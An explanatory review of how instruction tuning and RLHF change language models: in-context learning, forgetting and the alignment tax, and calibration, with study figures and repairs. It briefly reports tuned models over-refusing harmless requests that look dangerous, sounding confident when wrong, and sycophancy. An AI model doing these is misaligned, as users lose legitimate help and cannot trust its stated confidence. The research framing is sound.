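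When a prompt contains labeled examples, a model can recognize a familiar task, such as judging sentiment, and rely on what it learned in training, or it can infer from the examples which label goes with which kind of text. To distinguish between these, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and negative ones positive. They left the correct answers to the test questions unchanged. A model that follows the examples should therefore score far below 50%, while one that relies on its training should stay above 50%.

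The experiment used 16 examples for each label and 100 test questions from each dataset. With all labels swapped, untuned PaLM models scored as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, scored no lower than random guessing at any size. Instruction tuning had made the models less likely to follow examples that contradicted a word's usual meaning.

But tuning improved in-context learning in another test. The test labeled its examples with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so prior knowledge of the labels could not help. The smallest Flan-PaLM model beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points on average.

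The results for OpenAI's models also contradict a general loss from tuning. text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with swapped ones, so it followed the swapped labels most of the time. If it had followed them as well as the normal ones, it would have scored 9.7%. davinci, which had no tuning, did not score clearly below 50% with swapped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not use the GPT models to measure the effect of tuning, because they could not tell whether the tuned and untuned versions had the same base. As the model index showed, text-davinci-002 and davinci had different bases.

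The effect of tuning on this ability seems to depend on the tuning data. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow swapped labels, although the training data contained no swapped labels. FeedME's data is unpublished, so it might have contained more material that encouraged learning from examples than Flan-PaLM's did.

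### Forgetting

In machine learning, forgetting means that training on new data overwrites something a network learned earlier. OpenAI's pretraining term, which added practice on random web text during tuning, raised the HellaSwag score by six points. This is good evidence of forgetting, because such practice should not have helped if tuning had only changed the format of answers.

The loss also grows with the amount of tuning. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), performance on standard tests fell as the reward rose during training. The paper compares several remedies, and the one with the best balance between reward and retained ability was also one of the simplest. It averages each weight of the model before RLHF with the same weight afterward:

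new weight = α × weight after RLHF + (1 − α) × weight before RLHF

The value of α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the tuning is kept. Averaging only the lower layers, which process the text first, improved both the reward and the test scores. According to the paper, both kinds of task use similar basic features, such as representations of words, so combining two versions of them can help with both.

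### Larger models and GPT-4

Before InstructGPT, Anthropic's researchers had considered whether alignment imposed a tax on performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they put a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless behavior before programming problems. The prompt lowered their smaller models' scores but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Prompting does not change a model's weights, so forgetting could not have caused the lower scores. The paper suggests that the prompt confused the smaller models.

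The effect of RLHF similarly depended on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, reports severe losses in small models. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and as well as before when it did. RLHF also made models that had already trained further on code better at programming, probably because they became better at following instructions.

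In OpenAI's results, tuning with PPO alone lowered SQuAD 2.0 scores more in larger models. With no examples in the prompt, the score fell by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. The three models' scores ranged from 52 to 64 before tuning and from 43 to 48 after it. An awkward answer format could have held all three to similar scores, because a model would lose points however well it understood the passage.

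GPT-4 provides the best evidence that RLHF doesn't have to lower accuracy overall. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the model before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. This average gives a 25-question contest the same weight as a 1,080-question medical test, but counting every question equally puts the base model ahead by only about 0.2 points.

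Scores on some exams changed a lot after tuning. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four questions. The medical test is larger, so it is more informative. Its score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, which is still close to what chance could produce.

OpenAI's prompts contained solved questions with explanations, which gave the base model a clear pattern to continue. The comparison is therefore good evidence that RLHF did little harm to GPT-4's knowledge and reasoning with prompts like these. It does not cover essays or other free responses, which OpenAI did not compare because its method of collecting them favored a model that could follow instructions.

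### The alignment tax in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat the alignment tax as a practical problem, usually as a form of forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = general test score before safety tuning − general test score after

The paper tries to keep the tax low by restricting each training step to changes that should barely change the model's loss on a set of reference data. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the tax similarly, as an average over several tests, but tries to reduce it by choosing which human preferences to train on.

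An average can hide a severe loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports such a case in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, after preference tuning on tasks involving financial filings. The method combined a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, with a supervised term meant to preserve abilities. Across eight training runs, the score fell by 0.55 points for extracting information, 3.52 for producing JSON (a structured data format) and 30 for a routing task, a mean loss of about 11 points.

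Most of the routing loss came fairly early, while the model was learning to separate better answers from worse ones. During the same period, the model temporarily produced many badly formatted answers, so format may again have contributed to the loss, but Yuan left measuring this directly to future work. The study also had no version without the supervised term, so it cannot show how much that term helped.

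Supervised tuning can lower accuracy in newer models too. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary supervised tuning followed by DPO severely lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on tests outside the training tasks, such as GSM8K and MMLU. The drop was smaller with a version of supervised tuning that limits how much the model can change in each step, an idea borrowed from PPO.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers should not accept lost ability as unavoidable. It reports that small amounts of safety data can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with little effect on its standard test scores, while too much makes it refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. A standard accuracy test could easily miss these unnecessary refusals.

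Another approach is to do part of the alignment during pretraining, when the model has fewer abilities to lose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data so that the model behaves better by default, before any tuning. The method had a marginal effect on general abilities and needs no new training algorithm. The paper counts difficulty of implementation as part of the alignment tax, because it makes developers less likely to adopt a safety method.

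## Where did tuning make a model's confidence less reliable?

Tuning most clearly made models' confidence less reliable on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. In open models from 2024 and 2025, the tuned versions' confidence was usually much higher than their accuracy, while most base versions' confidence roughly matched it. GPT-4 and an early Anthropic assistant had also become overconfident after RLHF. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is incomplete because nobody appears to have measured code-davinci-002 and the models tuned from it with the same method.

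### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculate

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

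Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can also cancel out. Pavlovic (2025) reviews such shortcomings in *Understanding Model Calibration* and suggests that researchers may keep using ECE because it is easy and intuitive.

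A low ECE doesn't make a model useful either. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question, which is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

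Researchers also have to choose what counts as confidence. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability that the model assigns to each letter. On an open-ended question, they can ask it many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. They can also ask the model to state a percentage, but the model generates that percentage as text, so it may differ widely from the token probabilities.

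### The missing measurement for GPT-3.5

HELM measured calibration alongside accuracy, but it can't show how tuning affected calibration. Liang and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the test and on how they prompted the models. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA. On film reviews, many models were both accurate and well calibrated.

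These are patterns across 30 models from different developers, and only two of the large ones had instruction tuning. text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on HellaSwag, so its poor calibration there could come from its tuning, its new base model, or whatever made accurate models in general too confident or too cautious on that test. Scores for code-davinci-002 would help separate these explanations, but HELM did not run it on the core tests.

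Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) did measure code-davinci-002's confidence, in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They asked it factual questions without giving it any text to look up the answers in, and used the average probability of the tokens in its answer as its confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 73.8% | 0.038 |
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 40.5% | 0.189 |
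| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 29.8% | 0.250 |

Most of the error was overconfidence. If all of it was, the model's average confidence was about 78% on TriviaQA and 55% on HotpotQA. Its confidence was 23 points lower on HotpotQA while its accuracy was 44 points lower, so its confidence only partly reflected how much harder that test was. If code-davinci-002 was a pure base model, a base model can evidently be badly calibrated before any tuning.

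Its confidence could still be used to pick out answers that were more likely to be right. On Natural Questions, the 10% of its answers with the highest confidence were right 83.1% of the time, about twice its overall accuracy.

The results also depended heavily on the number of examples in the prompt and on how confidence was measured. On Natural Questions, ECE was 0.117 with two examples in the prompt, 0.244 with eight and 0.134 with 64. When Si and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers, ECE improved to 0.143 on Natural Questions but worsened to 0.119 on TriviaQA. A fair test of tuning would give the base model and the models derived from it the same prompts and measure their confidence in the same way.

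Si and colleagues report no calibration figures for the tuned descendants. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) measured the confidence of text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo by agreement between samples, but it tested them on reasoning problems, so its results are not comparable with these.

One indirect clue comes from Santurkar's team, who found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer to an opinion question. If it did the same on factual questions and got 70% of them right, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.29. But opinion questions have no correct answers, so this finding doesn't show whether the model was as confident on factual ones.

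### Early comparisons before and after RLHF

The first clear evidence came from Anthropic, four months before ChatGPT's launch. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied base models, but they also briefly tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this, and the same value worked on several tests.

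A higher temperature evens out a model's probabilities. If a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first option's share to about 68%. That option is still the model's first choice, so accuracy does not change.

Changing only the temperature could correct most of the miscalibration, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. The model was still surer of its correct answers than of its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change cannot fix.

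OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 showed a similar loss of calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before RLHF, but much less closely afterward. Anthropic's result came eight months earlier, although Xiao and colleagues credit OpenAI's report with the first observation of the effect. GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain its worse calibration.

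ChatGPT users don't see token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to state how confident they were. For both models, the stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, even after a temperature correction. The paper's expected calibration error (ECE) values can't be compared directly with others because the team squared the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so a gap of 0.2 counts as only 0.04.

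### How large the loss is in newer models

Open models allow a cleaner test, because developers often release both the base and tuned versions of the same model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six such pairs on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

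| Model | Accuracy, base / tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8% / 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% / 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% / 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% / 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% / 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
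| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% / 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but more than tripled average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write this increase of 0.131 as 13.1%, which is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The chat template raised ECE by another 0.027.

Calibration worsened even more on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07 before tuning and between 0.33 and 0.66 after it. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the tuned model's average confidence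 was about 93%.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching improvement in accuracy. This direct measurement is consistent with the earlier estimate.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. In the table, tuning added 0.02 to the ECE of the larger Llama model and 0.32 to that of the smaller Gemma. Xiao and colleagues found that Meta's official 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was decently calibrated, so they studied a version tuned by others instead.

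Asking a tuned model to state its confidence no longer looks like an easy way around poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six tuned models, in chat format, to give a percentage for each possible answer. They also asked whether each answer was true and measured the probability each model gave to the word "true". The stated percentages were worse calibrated in all six models, with ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71.

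This seems to contradict Tian's result, which may be because the two tests differ. Tian and colleagues asked the models for their confidence in answers they had chosen. The 2026 test had the models rate all four options, three of which were wrong, as if each were their own answer. A model that stated 95% every time would have an ECE of 0.70 on such a test, however accurate its own answers were. The result shows that these models readily state high confidence in wrong answers presented as their own, but it may exaggerate how misleading their percentages are in ordinary use.

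Stated confidence could be far off even for answers that models chose themselves. Scale, an AI data company, tested OpenAI's reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The o1 model of December 2024 got 8% right, with an average stated confidence of 93%. The later o3 got about 20% right, with an average confidence of 55%. That was a large improvement, but o3's average confidence was still more than twice its accuracy.

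Tuning looks better on entropy calibration, which compares the uncertainty in a model's own long texts with its average loss on human-written text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning narrowed the gap between the two in most of the model families tested. Llama 3 was an exception, though the researchers suspected a technical fault in their setup of the model. So tuning can bring the overall randomness of a model's writing closer to the right level while making the model too sure of particular facts.

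### Why rewards push confidence up

Next-token training favors accurate confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions like it, the model's preferred answer is right with frequency a. If the model gives that answer a probability of c, its average loss is

−a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model's average loss is lowest when its confidence equals its accuracy. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.673 at 60% confidence, 0.696 at 70% and 1.848 at 99%. Training to minimize this loss therefore tends to remove overconfidence.

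Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to free-form answers, where a model can word the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris". They prove that a model is calibrated over the meanings of its answers exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in those meanings would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment of this kind should be easy to learn if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

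A reward changes the incentive. If the model gets 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, its average reward in the same example is

a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being correct, and a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward rises steadily from 0.52 if it gives the likelier answer 60% of the time to 0.60 if it always gives that answer. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for that answer toward 100%, even though the answer has only a 60% chance of being correct. RLHF rewards predicted human preference instead of correctness, but a small advantage in reward for one answer has the same effect unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect.

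If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a model that reflected their views would give that response 60% of the pair's combined probability. Aligned models tend to give it more, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. This tendency also makes outputs less varied. The researchers argue that it carries over to multiple-choice exams, where the model puts almost all its probability on one letter even when that letter is wrong.

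Preference collapse concerns token probabilities, but a second mechanism could affect the confidence models express in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) traces overconfidence to the reward models used in PPO, which often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Training against such a reward model teaches a model to sound confident.

The chat format is a third influence on confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models the same answer twice, once as the assistant's reply and once as the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence. This is a little surprising because RLHF can also make models more sycophantic, meaning that they adjust to what the user believes, which might lead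 them to favor the user's answer.

### Does supervised tuning do harm too?

The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 had only supervised tuning. This tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so in theory it need not harm calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues found support for this in three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral's base model, a version with supervised tuning, and a version with supervised tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). They sampled 50 answers to each question, used another language model to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two.

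Zhu and colleagues (2023) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. In their experiments, instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, and RLHF afterwards had little further effect, even after three passes through the data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found visible overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, regardless of the tuning dataset.

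The choice of tuning data may explain part of the disagreement. The theory guarantees calibration only on questions similar to the training data, and tuning instructions can differ greatly from exam questions. Zhu and colleagues found that synthetic data with an unrepresentative mix of examples harmed calibration more. RLHF might also appear harmless if supervised tuning has already made the model overconfident. FeedME's data is unpublished, so these studies don't establish how much calibration text-davinci-002 lost.

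Longer reasoning can worsen calibration even in models that haven't been tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including on school math problems, and size made little difference. When the base models wrote out a chain of thought, they became underconfident on math. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of their answers to match that accuracy.

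This fits the theory, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand. It also confounds comparisons between tuned and base models, because a tuned model that reasons at length by default may differ in calibration from a base model that answers immediately, even if tuning itself had no effect. The MMLU comparison avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters before writing anything.

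### Why models guess instead of admitting uncertainty

A well-calibrated model can still give false answers, for example by stating a date it is only 30% sure of. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes this partly to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

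Kalai and colleagues give SWE-bench as an example, a set of 2,294 software problems where a faulty repair scores the same as a response that admits uncertainty. A penalty would change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worth making only when

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With a three-point penalty, that threshold rises to 75%. The model can follow such a rule only if its confidence is reliable, so a poorly calibrated model would start to lose points.

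The usual scoring does not penalize a model for unreliable confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because developers optimize what they measure and generally do not measure calibration.

However, calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that assigns 0% confidence to every answer has no calibration error if it is always wrong and the largest possible error if it is always right.

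### What the repairs cost

Temperature scaling is the fix that takes the least work. Someone with access to a model's probabilities finds the temperature that gives the lowest error on a set of questions with known answers, then uses it on new questions. This cannot raise accuracy, and it applies the same temperature to every answer.

Xiao and colleagues compared it with a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, using four models that had become overconfident after RLHF or DPO. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions like those used to correct the overconfidence.

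| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion parameters | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The extra tuning worked best on all four models and raised their accuracy slightly. Its name is misleading, though, because the researchers left out the method's optional penalty for calibration error after finding that it made little difference. This version is ordinary supervised training on 3,000 exam questions, so the models may have improved partly because they had practiced the format.

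On a different multiple-choice test, temperature scaling did as well as the extra tuning on the Llama model and better on Vicuna, but the extra tuning did much better on Olmo 2 and Mistral. Its expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.023 on Olmo 2, compared with 0.116 for temperature scaling, and 0.042 on Mistral, compared with 0.099. The extra tuning hasn't been tested on free-form answers, and it requires more training and a supply of questions with known answers.

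A second version trained the models to predict the questions as well as the answers, and did use the calibration term. It raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% on questions like those in the training data, but left its ECE at 0.090. Training only on the calibration term left the model guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

Label smoothing acts earlier, during instruction tuning. Instead of giving 100% to the correct token, the training target gives it slightly less and spreads the rest over the other tokens, so training rewards extreme confidence less. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that this reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with minimal loss of accuracy. Label smoothing helped much less in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which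 applied it to models that were already overconfident. Mistral's ECE fell only from 0.201 to 0.187, and its accuracy on the unfamiliar test dropped by almost six points.

Model merging needs no training. Hu and colleagues mixed the weights of a base model and its tuned version, much like the averaging that reduced accuracy losses in the previous section. On GPQA, the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had 29.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.320. A mixture of 70% tuned model and 30% base model had 33.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.065. The researchers tried many mixtures, so the small gain in accuracy may come partly from picking the best one, but the improvement in calibration is too large to explain that way.

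Merging in more of the base model made the tuned model worse at following instructions and more toxic, though no mixture was less safe than the base model. Merging also requires the weights of both versions, so customers who use a model only through an API cannot do it.

Those customers could try presenting the model's answer as their own when they ask how sure it is. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the form of the question. This method requires an extra request for each answer, and for the larger Llama model it did not significantly change the ECE of stated confidence.

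Researchers with access to a model's internals can also switch off the parts that contribute to confident mistakes. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, did this with attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They typically used fewer than 50 examples to find the heads to disable, and disabling six to eight worked well. This improved calibration on five multiple-choice tests while maintaining accuracy. But at least one of the three models was a base model, so the method is not specific to the effects of tuning.

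The most direct approach is to change the reward. Leng and colleagues corrected either the reward model or the way PPO calculates rewards, so that sounding confident no longer raised the reward by itself. Developers can also reward calibration alongside correctness, for example by subtracting the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. On average, that penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) includes calibration in the reward in its own way, and its models were both more accurate and much better calibrated than models trained only on correctness. These methods require rerunning the reinforcement learning, so they are the most expensive of the repairs and mostly available to developers.
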